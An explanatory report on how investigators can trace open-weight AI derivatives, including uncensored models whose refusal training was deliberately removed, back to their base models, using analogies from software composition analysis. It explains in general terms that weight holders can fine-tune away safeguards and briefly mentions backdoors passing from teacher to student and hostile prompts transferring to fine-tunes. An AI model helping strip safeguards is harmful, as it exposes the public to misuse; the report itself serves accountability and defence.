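# Tracing modified open-weight AI models back to their base models after safeguards are removed

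## Open-weight models, their derivatives and their safeguards

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, so that anyone can download, run and change it. Well-known examples are Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on computers that the developer or its partners control, and users can only exchange messages with it over the internet.

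People often modify popular open-weight models. They retrain a model for a special task, shrink it to fit on a laptop or blend it with another model, and many then publish the result under a new name. Some undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. The model they started from is the base model, and the modified model they publish is a derivative. Many engineers use "base model" only for a model that hasn't yet been trained to follow instructions, but for tracing origins it is more useful to apply the term to any model from which another was made. An uncensored derivative is one whose safeguards somebody removed on purpose, and its lineage is the chain of models it came from. How much of that lineage an outsider can recover depends first on how each change altered the model's weights.

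### Weights and training

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It turns the text into lists of numbers and multiplies them by large tables of numbers called matrices, with a few simple steps in between. The entries in the matrices are the model's weights. A model with 27 billion weights takes up about 54 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per weight. The number, size and order of the matrices make up the architecture. Many models with no common ancestor share an architecture.

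The weights start out random. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over a vast body of text, has it predict each next token, measures the error, and nudges every weight in the direction that would have made the error smaller. With w for a weight, L for the error and η for a small step size, each nudge is:

w(new) = w(old) − η · ∂L/∂w

After pretraining on trillions of tokens, the model can continue almost any text plausibly and has most of the knowledge it will ever have. Pretraining is by far the most expensive stage. Two developers who pretrain separately start from different random numbers, so their final weight matrices do not match entry by entry, even when the architectures are the same.

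Fine-tuning applies the same rule to a much smaller, chosen set of examples, and it starts from the pretrained weights instead of random ones. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions, and anyone with the file can use it again for purposes of their own. Here is a tiny invented weight matrix before and after a fine-tune:

```
      before                    after                     change
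 0.412 -0.087  0.233      0.413 -0.085  0.232      +0.001 +0.002 -0.001
-0.156  0.340  0.021     -0.157  0.343  0.021      -0.001 +0.003  0.000
 0.078 -0.295  0.507      0.077 -0.294  0.509      -0.001 +0.001 +0.002
```

If the inputs to this matrix are 1, 2 and 1, the first output is 0.412 × 1 − 0.087 × 2 + 0.233 × 1 = 0.471 before the fine-tune and 0.475 after it. A shift that small does little alone, but text passes through hundreds of much larger matrices, and the update rule adjusts all their entries towards the same goal, so the effects add up to a visible change in behaviour. Yet the change to this matrix is only about half of one per cent of its original size (0.0047 against 0.85), measuring size as the square root of the sum of the squared entries. How far real fine-tunes move the weights varies considerably with the amount of data and the step size.

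### The common ways of changing a model

The example shows full fine-tuning, in which every weight is free to move. Many people cannot afford this for a large model, since the computer has to keep track of an update for every entry. They train an adapter instead, most often by a method with the name LoRA (low-rank adaptation). The original matrix W stays frozen, and the modifier trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

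W(new) = W + B·A

A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix W has about 16.8 million entries. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the adapter they form has 131,072 entries, less than one per cent as many. A modifier can publish the adapter alone, as a small file that is useless without the base model, or add it into W and publish the result, which looks like any other complete model.

Merging needs no training. The modifier combines the weight matrices of two or more models entry by entry, in the simplest version by averaging. If the top left entry of a matrix is 0.413 in one derivative and 0.409 in another, it is 0.411 in the merged model. This generally works only when the models descend from the same base model, because otherwise the entries at matching positions are unrelated. A merged model has more than one parent, so its lineage branches.

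Quantisation saves memory by storing each weight with less precision. With four bits, a weight can take only 16 possible values. If those values are 0.07 apart, the top row of the matrix before fine-tuning (0.412, −0.087, 0.233) becomes 0.42, −0.07 and 0.21. This rounding changes the weights much more than the fine-tuning did. Every entry of the fine-tuned matrix rounds to the same value as its counterpart in the original, so the two matrices would be identical after quantisation. A perfect match is unlikely in a model with billions of weights, because some would land on different sides of a rounding boundary. Quantisation can still blur the difference between a base model and its derivative, while leaving both recognisable as members of the same family.

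Pruning removes weights that seem to contribute little. The modifier either sets individual weights to zero (the 0.021 in the example would be zeroed first) or cuts out whole rows, columns or layers, then usually trains the remaining weights a little to recover lost performance. Cutting rows changes the shape of a matrix, so anyone comparing it with the original must first work out which rows correspond.

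Continued pretraining is the most extensive of these changes. It applies the pretraining procedure to a large new body of text, such as medical text or text in another language, and can move the weights far from their original values. No sharp boundary separates it from a very long fine-tune.

In distillation, a developer collects the outputs of one model, the teacher, and trains another, the student, to produce similar ones. No weights pass from teacher to student, so the student is not a derivative of the teacher in the sense of a model made by changing, compressing or combining another's weights. But the student is often a fine-tune of a third, open-weight model. Its answers then resemble the teacher's even though its weights derive from the third model, which could easily mislead an investigation.

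### Why the holder of the file can remove the safeguards

When a chatbot refuses to help with a crime, it is usually because its developer fine-tuned it to refuse. The developer trained the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or rewarded it for refusing, and this changed the model's weights. The same weight matrices produce refusals, recipes and French translations, and the model file contains no list of forbidden topics or separate refusal program.

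A company that runs a closed model can screen requests and answers with software, log use, suspend accounts, and correct or withdraw the model. None of these protections carries over to a model that people download and run themselves. Some developers publish separate filtering models alongside their open-weight releases, but the person running the system decides whether to switch them on.

Anyone who holds a model's weights can change its learned behaviour, including its refusals. A licence may forbid this but cannot technically prevent it. Removing refusals also costs far less than pretraining, since the aim is to alter one tendency and keep nearly all of the model's capabilities. Developers can make removal somewhat less useful, for instance by leaving hazardous texts out of the pretraining data so that the model has less dangerous knowledge to reveal, but they cannot recall copies already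 in circulation.

The same economics give some reason to hope that modified models will stay traceable. A modifier who wants a capable model without refusals has an incentive to leave most of the weights alone, because they also hold the capability. But this is only an argument about incentives, and a modifier who wants to hide the model's origin may be willing to pay for more extensive changes.

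### The scale in late 2026

Most of this activity passes through Hugging Face, a company that runs the main public site for sharing models. Its *Models* page lists 3,192,960 models. According to Hugging Face's summer report, as cited by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), the number of public models rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026, which works out to about 2,500 a day.

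Most of these models have few users. According to the same article, 85.6% of them have been downloaded fewer than 200 times, and 1.5% account for 99.2% of all downloads. People build on popular models, so the list of plausible base models is fairly short, which makes tracing easier. But the particular derivative that someone has put to use may be one of millions of obscure uploads, which makes it harder to identify.

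Families of derivatives have become very large. According to the analyst firm Constellation Research, the summer report counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, growing by roughly 180 to 210 a day, and 82,506 of Google's models. By the autumn report, the Qwen figure had passed 170,000, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). The third-largest source in the summer count was Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantised and ready-to-fine-tune versions of other people's models, so many derivatives are at least two steps from the original developer. The modifier is also not always a person. 凤凰网 reported that software identifying itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories on Hugging Face in September 2026 (a repository is the page and files of one model, dataset or application).

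An uncensored derivative starts with the capabilities of its base model, and the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier models had similar gaps at release, with Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind and DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a lag of about 4.4 months, based on a fit to data from the evaluation group METR on how long a task models can complete.

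Broad measures like these hide how much the gap between open-weight and leading models varies by task. According to 凤凰网's account of the autumn report, two open-weight models solved 69% of the tasks in a software engineering test, compared with 74% for the leading model. In a test of scientific work, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13%, compared with 63% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and most of the open-weight models scored below 10%. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case open-weight models are further behind the frontier than these measures suggest.

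The best evidence on which kinds of derivative people download comes from *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), which draws on Hugging Face's internal download logs from June 2020 to August 2025. Annotators reviewed by hand the 2,875 models that made the weekly top 200 at some point, which drew about half of all downloads. They recorded whether each model was built from another model's weights and how its makers had then modified it.

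| Kind of change | Downloads, by first change | Downloads, by second change | 2025 downloads of models with this trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 21% | 4% | 6.5% (instruction fine-tuning only) |
| Continued pretraining | 16% | 7% | not given |
| Adapters and similar methods | not given | 5% | 8.8% |
| Quantisation | 4% | not given | 12.2% |
| Merging | not given | not given | 1.3% |

The first column alone implies that at least two in five downloads were of a model made from another model. The last column covers only 2025 and counts traits rather than steps in a lineage, so its numbers need not match the others. Quantised models' share of downloads rose to the 2025 figure shown there from 3.8% in 2024. Longpre and colleagues also report that models with two or more rounds of derivation made up 7% of downloads. This is hard to reconcile with the second-round shares, which add up to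 16%, so the figures for longer lineages are best treated as rough.

These shares may also not hold for chatbots, because the sample covers models of every type, including image generators and small classifiers, and text generators made up only about a fifth of downloads in 2025. The shares do not measure how much outsiders change, because the definition of a derived model does not exclude a company's fine-tune of its own pretrained model. The downloads of lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, which mainly repackage other developers' models, are a better sign of the outsiders' role. Together these three groups had over 22% of recent downloads.

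### A chatbot with no name

Suppose a website sells access to a chatbot under its own brand name, without naming a supplier. The chatbot refuses nothing, including requests that every major developer trains its models to refuse. An investigator, perhaps from a regulator or the developer of a suspected base model, wants to know which base model the chatbot came from and who modified it.

In one possible history, a large company released an open-weight model with ordinary safeguards, and a hobbyist removed them and uploaded the result. Someone else quantised the hobbyist's version, and a third account copied the quantised file to another site under a new name. The chatbot service downloaded that copy and may never have heard of the hobbyist. The hobbyist and the person who quantised the file are modifiers, and the third account is a redistributor.

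At first, the investigator has only query access, which means they can send the chatbot prompts and read its answers, as any customer can. If a hosting company or a court later hands over the files, they also have weight access and can compare the model's weights directly with those of candidate base models. They may also find an upload page where the publisher has declared the model's origin, truthfully or not.

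Even a perfect comparison of weights could only tie the chatbot to the large company's model. The weights don't record who last altered them, so to find the hobbyist, the investigator would need upload histories, account details or the cooperation of the people who run the service.

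## How software composition analysis recognises reused code

Most programs contain code that somebody else wrote, such as a library for decompressing files or decoding images, and the finished product often carries no record of it. Software composition analysis (SCA) identifies the outside components in a program. An SCA tool can read what the developers declared, or it can compare the code with a database of known components. Comparison needs no cooperation from the developers, so it is the closer parallel to tracing an AI model whose publisher has hidden or misstated its origin.

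### Reading the manifest

A manifest is a file in which developers list the components their program needs, so that a package manager (a program that downloads and installs components) can fetch them. Gu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Third-Party Library Detection*, give this line from an Android app as an example:

```
implementation 'com.android.support:appcompat-v7:28.0.0'
```

The line that declares a component has three parts, which identify the group that publishes it, the component itself and the version. An SCA tool collects these lines, often to produce a software bill of materials (SBOM), an inventory that gives each component's version, origin and licence. Gu and colleagues had to write a special tool to do this reliably, because developers may keep version numbers in a separate file and declare some components that are used only for testing and never reach the finished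 app.

A bigger weakness is that a manifest lists only what a developer put in it. Developers also copy files straight from other projects. *Effective Construction of Feature Database of Fingerprinting Functions for Code-Clone SCA* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that this is much more common in languages without a popular package manager, such as C and C++. *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source* (He, Mockus and colleagues, 2026) reports 690,500 apparent cases of file copying in a 0.1% sample of the changes in a very large collection of open-source project histories. Only 4.3% came with a usable pointer to the source, and only 2.0% with a version. These percentages are low estimates, because the researchers searched the accompanying messages and discussions but only part of each file. Still, only about 10% of copies of whole third-party libraries had a usable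 pointer to the source, though these are the copies most expected to have one.

PointCloudLibrary, a library for processing 3D data, contained code copied from the compression library zlib, and a known security flaw in that code stayed unpatched for nearly nine years. The copy had no manifest entry, so tools that relied on manifests could not connect it to the published warning.

### Four types of code clone

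Where the manifest is missing or wrong, an SCA tool has to look for code clones. A code clone is a piece of code copied from another, exactly or with changes, although researchers also use the term for any two pieces of code that are similar enough. They usually distinguish four types. Take this code, which adds up a list of prices:

```
total = 0
for price in prices:
    total = total + price
```

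A type 1 clone is an exact copy apart from comments, spacing and layout:

```
total = 0      # start from zero
for price in prices:
  total = total + price
```

A type 2 clone keeps the structure but has different names, data types or fixed values:

```
s = 0
for x in items:
    s = s + x
```

In a type 3 clone, somebody has also added, removed or changed statements. This one leaves out negative amounts, such as refunds:

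```
s = 0
for x in items:
    if x > 0: s = s + x
```

A type 4 clone does the same job as the original in code written differently:

```
def add_up(prices):
    if not prices: return 0
    return prices[0] + add_up(prices[1:])
```

These definitions follow *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (2026), but usage varies. *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection* (2025) reports that the field has no precise definition of a clone, and that early descriptions of types 3 and 4 differ significantly from those now in common use. *Detecting Essence Code Clones via Information Theoretic Analysis* (2025) describes a scheme that handles the blurred boundary between these types by grading clones on similarity. A clone scoring 0.9 or more is a very strong type 3, and everything below 0.5 goes into a mixed category of weak type 3 and type 4. The same paper sets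 the minimum clone size at six lines or 50 tokens, so all the examples above would be too short to count.

Types 1 to 3 can be evidence of copying if the code is long and unusual enough. Type 4 is much weaker evidence, since programmers working independently will often solve the same problem in different ways. *Evaluating Small-Scale Code Models for Code Clone Detection* (2025) notes that type 4 is also the hardest for conventional tools to detect. Derived models differ from their base models by similar degrees, and distillation is closest to type 4.

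### Winnowing: finding a shared passage

A tool that searches for copies can't compare every line of a program with every line ever published. *Winnowing* (Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, 2003) describes a way to keep only a small sample of each document and still be sure to catch any shared passage above a chosen length. MOSS, a widely used service for detecting plagiarism in programming assignments, uses this method.

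The method starts by removing differences that don't matter. The paper's example is a line from a pop song, "A do run run run, a do run run". Without spaces, punctuation and capitals it becomes:

```
adorunrunrunadorunrun
```

The next step is to take every run of k characters. With k = 5, the runs are adoru, dorun, orunr and so on, 17 in all. A hash function turns each run into a number. The same run always gives the same number, and different runs almost never do. Here are the runs in order, each with the invented hash that the paper gives it:

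```
adoru 77   dorun 74   orunr 42   runru 17   unrun 98   nrunr 50
runru 17   unrun 98   nruna  8   runad 88   unado 67   nador 39
adoru 77   dorun 74   orunr 42   runru 17   unrun 98
```

Storing all of them would take more space than the text itself. Winnowing slides a window of w hashes along the list and keeps the smallest hash in each window. If two are equally small, it keeps the one further to the right. With w = 4, and counting positions from zero, the first six windows give:

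```
window          smallest hash
77 74 42 17     17 (position 3)
74 42 17 98     17 (position 3 again)
42 17 98 50     17 (position 3 again)
17 98 50 17     17 (position 6)
98 50 17 98     17 (position 6 again)
50 17 98  8      8 (position 8)
```

The other eight windows add the hash value 39 at position 11 and another hash value of 17 at position 15. Neighbouring windows usually have the same smallest hash, so winnowing keeps only five of the 17 hashes. To compare two documents, a tool looks for kept hashes that occur in both.

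Now suppose that another document contains the eight characters "adorunru". They hold four runs of five characters (adoru, dorun, orunr and runru), whose hashes, 77, 74, 42 and 17, fill one four-hash window. Winnowing picks a hash from a window based only on the hashes inside it, so it keeps 17 in both documents, whatever text surrounds the shared passage, and this common hash reveals the match.

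The same argument works for any k and w. A passage of n characters contains n − k + 1 runs, so it fills a window of w hashes when n = w + k − 1. Any shared passage at least that long always produces a match, but shorter ones may be missed. For example, if the other document shared only the seven characters "adorunr", the common hashes would be 77, 74 and 42. Winnowing would miss this copy because every window in the song line that contains one of these hashes also contains a smaller one, so none of them is kept.

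Simpler ways of choosing hashes don't give this guarantee. If a tool kept every tenth hash, adding one character at the start of a document would shift all the positions and could destroy every match. Keeping the hashes divisible by a fixed number avoids that problem but can leave long gaps. In 500,000 web pages, Schleimer and colleagues found a stretch of over 29,900 characters in which no hash was divisible by 50. They calculate that, on random text, this rule would miss a given passage of the guaranteed length about 13.5% of the time if it kept as many hashes as winnowing. Winnowing keeps about 2/(w + 1) of all hashes on average. In the web test, with k = 50 and w = 100, it kept about 2% of hashes and guaranteed detection of every shared passage of 149 characters or more.

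MOSS can replace every variable name in program code with the same letter before hashing, which turns a type 2 clone into an exact copy. An edit changes only the hashes of the runs that contain it, so a type 3 clone still matches wherever the unedited stretches are long enough. MOSS also discards matches with code that the teacher handed out to the whole class. In the researchers' informal experience, each kind of document has a value of k at which matches are probably the result of copying, and a slightly smaller value produces many obvious false matches.

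### Recognising a component that somebody has changed

To identify which component a program contains, a tool has to find shared passages and decide how much overlap is enough and who copied from whom. *CENTRIS* (Woo, Park and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool of the same name, built to do this for components that developers have cut down, rearranged or edited.

CENTRIS uses a database of 10,241 popular C and C++ projects from the code-sharing site GitHub, in 229,326 versions with 80 billion lines of code. It splits the code into functions (named blocks that each do one job), strips out comments and spacing, and computes a locality-sensitive hash for each function. This kind of hash gives similar values for similar texts, whereas an ordinary hash changes completely when one character changes. CENTRIS treats two functions as identical if the distance between their hashes is zero, and as similar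 if it is no more than 30, so a lightly edited function still matches. Most functions stay the same from one version to the next, and storing each only once reduced the database from 2.2 billion functions to 49 million.

Counting shared functions is not enough to show that one program contains another, because components often contain other components. For example, the database program ArangoDB and the cryptocurrency project Ripple both include functions from RocksDB, a storage library. An earlier tool, DéjàVu, wrongly identified Ripple as a component of ArangoDB because of these shared functions.

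CENTRIS avoids false matches on borrowed code by removing that code from every project in its database before it examines the target program. Suppose a wallet program copied 800 of its 2,000 functions from a storage library, and the target program contains those 800 functions but none of the wallet's own. A plain comparison would find 40% of the wallet in the target and report a false match.

To find out what the wallet borrowed, CENTRIS looks up when each shared function first appeared in each project, using the release date of the earliest version that contains it. It then computes:

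```
share = shared functions that appeared in the library
        no later than in the wallet
        / all functions in the library
      = 800 / 1,000 = 80%
```

If the share is at least 10%, CENTRIS removes all the shared functions from the wallet's entry. This leaves the wallet's own 1,200 functions, none of which occur in the target, so its score falls to zero. The library still correctly scores 80%. Without the dates, CENTRIS could not determine which project had copied the code and might remove functions from the library's entry that the library's own developers wrote.

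Removing borrowed code can also reveal a real match. ArangoDB contains only 3.6% of a component called Velocypack, which is under the 10% threshold. But Velocypack included a testing library, and once CENTRIS had removed it, ArangoDB contained 12% of Velocypack's own code.

Woo and colleagues chose the threshold by comparing all the projects in the database with one another. An automatic check counted a match as correct if, for example, the component's name appeared in the path of the copied files.

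| Threshold | Components reported | Confirmed automatically |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 358,696 | 8,927 |
| 5% | 117,854 | 8,202 |
| 10% | 14,997 | 8,066 |
| 15% | 13,370 | 7,478 |
| 20% | 12,274 | 6,932 |

Raising the threshold from zero to 10% removed 96% of the reports but only a tenth of the confirmed ones. Two people then spent two weeks checking the reports that the automatic method had not confirmed. In total, 13,576 of the 14,997 reports were correct, so precision was 91%. Precision depended heavily on removing borrowed code. In four programs examined more closely, CENTRIS reported 87 correct components and 5 wrong ones, but without that step it reported 1,706 wrong ones.

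Recall, the share of true components that the tool found, is less certain. Woo and colleagues report 94%, but they counted as missed only the 861 components that passed the automatic check at a threshold of zero and fell below 10%. They compared these with all the correct matches, including those that only the human checkers confirmed. Counting only the correct matches that passed the automatic check gives 90%. Neither figure includes components missing from the database.

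In the same experiment, developers had modified 95% of the components that CENTRIS detected. On average they used just under half of a component's code, and they often changed some of what they kept. Choi and Woo later pointed out that reused code may also mix several versions of a component, so no single version number describes it correctly. By comparison, a fine-tune or a quantised copy normally keeps nearly all of the base model's structure, which should make it easier to recognise than a fragment of a library.

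The code with the earliest recorded date is not always the original. *JC-Finder* (2025), which presents a tool for Java, describes libraries whose developers release a program first and publish its source code only with a later version. If someone else releases a copy of that code in the meantime, the original looks like the copy. A study by He and colleagues combined dates with clues such as a project's popularity. One of the researchers checked 502 of the resulting attributions by hand and found that 89.5% were right. The most common error was that the true source was missing from the collection, and in 11 cases a wrong date made a later copy look like the earliest.

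### Compiled programs

CENTRIS needs source code, the text that programmers write. But companies usually ship only binaries, the machine instructions that a compiler makes from the source. Compilation discards comments and most variable names, and can merge or rearrange functions. Tools for binaries therefore compare what remains, such as error messages, some function names and the pattern of which function calls which. *RelicBOM* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 study of eleven such tools that found an average recall below 60% on 1,873 libraries.

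Yu and colleagues tested how well tools identify components that are missing from their databases. They collected 1,173 binaries from Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, whose components were in none of the databases they checked. Four existing tools each identified at most 0.3% of the components. Their own tool, RelicBOM, prompts a language model to propose components based on the readable text left in a binary, then uses fixed rules to reject any proposal that the file does not support. It identified 39.6% of the components, and 78.7% of its reports were correct.

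The existing tools' low scores are weak evidence of their usual performance, because the researchers deliberately left out everything the tools could recognise. The test does show how completely a matching tool depends on its list of candidates. RelicBOM has a different weakness, which is that it depends on text the original developers happened to leave behind. The project's name was missing from 198 of the files, and somebody who wanted to hide a component's origin would have a reason to remove such text.

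In binaries, it can also be hard to tell whether one program copied another or both reused the same code. *DERED* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of minizip and lzbench, which match because both contain the compression library bzip2, although neither copied from the other. Chang and colleagues call this deceptive reuse, and argue that a match is symmetrical whereas reuse runs in one direction. Two uncensored derivatives of the same base model would resemble each other for the same reason, even if they were made independently.

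DERED tries to recover the direction from the structure of the programs. It examines how central the shared functions are in each program's network of calls, and how they connect to the functions that each program offers to others. In the researchers' tests on their own data, it identified libraries with an F1 score of 97.7% (F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only if both are). Similar tools have scored much lower in independent tests. Gu and colleagues ran ten published detectors on more than 6,000 real Android apps whose components they had established from the build files. The best F1 score was 60.15% and the worst was 2.26%.

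### Searching an archive of all public code

A code archive can also help show where a given file has appeared before. The largest is Software Heritage, which the French research institute Inria launched in 2016 in partnership with UNESCO. It copies public code and its development history from thousands of sites, and keeps the copies even after the original site closes. By May 2026 it held almost 30 billion different source files, according to *Art in Humanity's Code* (2026). *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (2026) reports that it covers more than 443 million repositories.

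*From Code Archival to Knowledge Graph* (2026) explains that Software Heritage computes each file's identifier from its content. Identical files therefore have the same identifier, whatever their names or locations. A folder's identifier depends on those of its files, and a version's identifier depends on those of its folders, so nobody can alter an old file without changing the identifiers of the folders and version that contain it. The method recognises only exact copies, because changing a single character gives the file a new identifier that doesn't resemble the old one. A content identifier for a model's weight file would have the same limitation.

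The archive's history partly makes up for this. A fork is a copy of a whole project that somebody develops separately, and it shares the record of earlier versions with the original even after the files have changed. *Did You Forkget It?* (2025) reports an experiment that used these shared histories to follow known security flaws from 7,162 projects into 2.2 million forks. It identified 135 serious flaws that were still unpatched, with a precision of 0.69, and the forks' maintainers confirmed nine of them.

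Even a complete archive may not show where a file came from. According to the description of Software Heritage's own search service, reproduced in Rust Digger's *swh provenance*, this question usually has no simple answer. The user might want the oldest version that contains the file, or the project it most properly belongs to. The oldest copy in the archive may itself have been copied from something that was never public.

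### Where code matching fails

Heavy rewriting defeats most of these methods. If a programmer writes new code for the same idea, or translates a program into another language, few shared passages or similar functions may remain. The result is at best a type 4 clone, and a tool sensitive enough to catch those will also flag independent work.

Obfuscation is the deliberate scrambling of code to make it hard to read. Ordinary build tools can have a similar effect even when developers are not trying to hide a component's origin. Android's standard compiler, R8, can remove unused code, shorten names and reorganise functions to make an app smaller and faster. Gu and colleagues name these transformations as one reason for the low scores in their test. Quantisation is a similar obstacle for models, since it is also a routine step that developers apply to the finished product.

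Very small fragments carry too little information to identify a source. Woo and colleagues point out that a line like "int i;" occurs in many unrelated programs, and Zhu and colleagues drop every function shorter than three lines. Such limits leave some real copying undetected. According to *JC-Finder*, Java developers often copy so little of a library that the amount falls below the CENTRIS threshold.

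Longer passages can also appear in unrelated works. When Schleimer and colleagues looked at the most frequent runs of text on the web, they found menus, legal disclaimers and repetitive strings. In code, standard licence notices and the starter files that programming tools generate also produce matches between unrelated projects. In He and colleagues' sample, 28.9% of the apparent copies were generated files, common defaults or coincidences, even though the method counted only exact matches of whole files. A match is evidence of reuse only to the extent that unrelated projects are unlikely to contain the same code.

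None of the methods can find code that is not in its database. Research tools for C and C++ have typically used about 12,000 popular projects, while the commercial product Black Duck had collected 6.3 million components. Zhu and colleagues sought a middle ground by analysing 385,000 projects and keeping the 193,026 that contributed most. This gave them 61.7 million distinct functions and improved recall by 22.65%. Their selection covers only 7.57% of the C projects on GitHub, because much of the rest adds little that is new.

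A gap in the database can also lead a tool to give a wrong answer rather than none. Yu and colleagues describe one tool that reports the closest version in its database when the exact one is missing, and another that sometimes reports a related library when the correct one is not among its candidates. Such gaps may be easier to close for AI models, because the list of plausible base models is fairly short. But an investigator whose collection lacks the right base model could still mistake a closely related model for it.

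### What companies use a match for

The most urgent use of software composition analysis is finding every product that contains a flawed component. When a security flaw is discovered in a library, its developers publish a warning that lists the affected versions. A company that knows which components its products contain can then find the library and replace it. Woo and colleagues checked the CENTRIS results against a public database of flaws and found 572 projects that contained at least one vulnerable component. In 27 of them, the latest version was still affected. One was the game engine Godot, which had copied the single file containing the flaw from an image library. Uploading a malicious picture could trigger it. Godot's developers fixed the flaw as soon as they heard about it.

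Without such a warning, repairs to copied code are slow. A study by He and colleagues traced 17,314 changes in which developers had copied files with known flaws. In 88% of them, the copied file belonged to a whole third-party library. When the researchers could detect a repair, it came a median of 640 days after the original developers had fixed the flaw. The exact corrected file later appeared in the project in 47% of the cases. That share rises to 84% if every later edit to the flawed file is counted as a possible repair.

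Companies also use matches to check that they comply with licences. Open-source code is free to use, but its licence sets conditions. Some licences only require a notice that credits the developers. Others, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL), require anyone who distributes a program containing the code to publish the whole program's source on the same terms. A company that unknowingly ships such code may breach the licence. Licences can also conflict. For example, the programming tool CodeLite, which is under version 2 of the GPL, included code under version 3, whose terms are incompatible.

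Matching files can also be weak evidence of a licence violation. He and colleagues compared the licences of projects that shared files and found 41,777 possible conflicts. They examined the 326 that involved the most prominent projects and confirmed 39, or 12%. In 98 of the other cases, both projects had taken the file from the same third party. In another 43, the suspected copier was the source of the file.

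## When one model counts as derived from another, and what publishers declare

An AI model may be a fine-tune of another, a blend of several, or an imitation trained on another's answers, and "derived" could cover all of these or only some. Researchers who study code clones have a similar problem because they lack a precise definition of a clone. According to Cisco, the networking and security company, two reviewers can give the same pair of models opposite labels and both have defensible reasons. In 2026 Cisco published a Model Provenance Constitution, which sets out the relationships the company counts as derivation.

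*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) points out that when a base model's licence carries conditions, checking compliance means tracing all its descendants, not just the models derived directly from it. Weaknesses can also pass from a base model to its derivatives. The paper cites an experiment in which hostile prompts developed against a pretrained model worked better on its fine-tuned derivatives than prompts developed against unrelated models did.

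### Two definitions of derivation

For Cisco, two models are linked only if a causal chain of weight derivation connects them. At least one of five conditions has to hold:

- direct descent, where somebody started training from another model's trained weights, as in fine-tuning or continued pretraining
- indirect descent, where somebody distilled the model from a teacher
- mechanical transformation, which covers quantisation, pruning, merging and conversion to another file format
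- identity, where the files match byte for byte
- transitivity, which covers any chain built from these steps

By the last condition, a quantised copy of a fine-tune of Llama still derives from Llama.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, define the opposite property, independence, and they define it statistically. Let θ⁰ stand for a model's random starting weights and A for everything that happens to them afterwards, including the choice of training data and the order in which the model sees it. Two finished models are then

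θ₁ = A₁(θ₁⁰) and θ₂ = A₂(θ₂⁰)

The Stanford researchers treat only the starting weights as random. If θ₁⁰ and θ₂⁰ were drawn independently, the finished models count as independent, whatever the training procedures A₁ and A₂ were. A fine-tune doesn't meet this condition because its training began from the other model's finished weights, so θ₂ = A₂(θ₁). A student model trained on a teacher's answers still counts as independent if it began from its own random weights, because those answers are part of A₂, which the definition treats as fixed.

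The Stanford definition also does not distinguish parent from child. If two hobbyists separately strip the safeguards from the same base model, their models are not independent under it, although neither came from the other. Each of Cisco's conditions describes a step from a parent to a child, which is closer to what people usually mean by "derived".

| Case | Cisco | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune, quantised copy or merge | Linked | Not independent |
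| Smaller model cut out of a larger one | Linked | Not independent |
| Student distilled from a teacher, starting from its own random weights | Linked | Independent |
| Two training runs from the same random starting weights | Not linked | Not independent |
| Same architecture or tokenizer, but separate training | Not linked | Independent |

### Distillation

The two definitions differ most over distillation, where Cisco's position is hard to apply. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Cisco and the company VAIL, explains that formal distillation creates a link under the Constitution, while training on synthetic data (text that another model wrote) currently does not. In practice these overlap. DeepSeek made its "R1-Distill" models by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on text that DeepSeek-R1 had generated, which could count as distillation, as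 the name suggests, or as training on synthetic data.

Under both definitions, a Qwen-based R1-Distill model descends from Qwen. The definitions may differ only on whether it also descends from DeepSeek-R1. NVIDIA built AceReason-Nemotron-7B on one of these models, and Chang and colleagues grouped it with the Qwen descendants based on the weights it started from.

There is a reasonable case for the wider definition, since a company worried about inherited flaws would want to know about a model's teacher. Chang and colleagues cite research in which specially constructed backdoors, hidden behaviours set off by a trigger, passed from a teacher to its student. But comparing weights cannot reveal a teacher. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), which presents a tool for tracing models from their weights, describes distillation as invisible to this kind of analysis by construction. The narrower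 definition is more useful for tracing an uncensored derivative, because it concerns whose weights the modifier took, and evidence in the files can often establish that.

### Other hard cases

A random seed is a number that fixes a sequence of random values, so two training runs with the same architecture and seed can start from identical weights. Under the Stanford definition the resulting models are not independent, but Cisco explicitly excludes them. An experiment in *Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) gives some support to Cisco's choice. Ritch's measure of distance between two models runs from 0 for a copy to about 1.57 for unrelated models. He applied it to two versions of Pythia-410M, a small research model whose developers published its intermediate states. Both versions started from the same weights and trained on nearly identical text, but one version's text had duplicate passages removed.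 The distance between them was 0.38 after 512 training steps, 1.46 after 4,000 and 1.55 at the end of training, after 143,000. By this measure, the similarity from their shared starting weights was almost gone before training was 3% complete. Random starting weights also contain no knowledge, so neither model took anything of value from the other.

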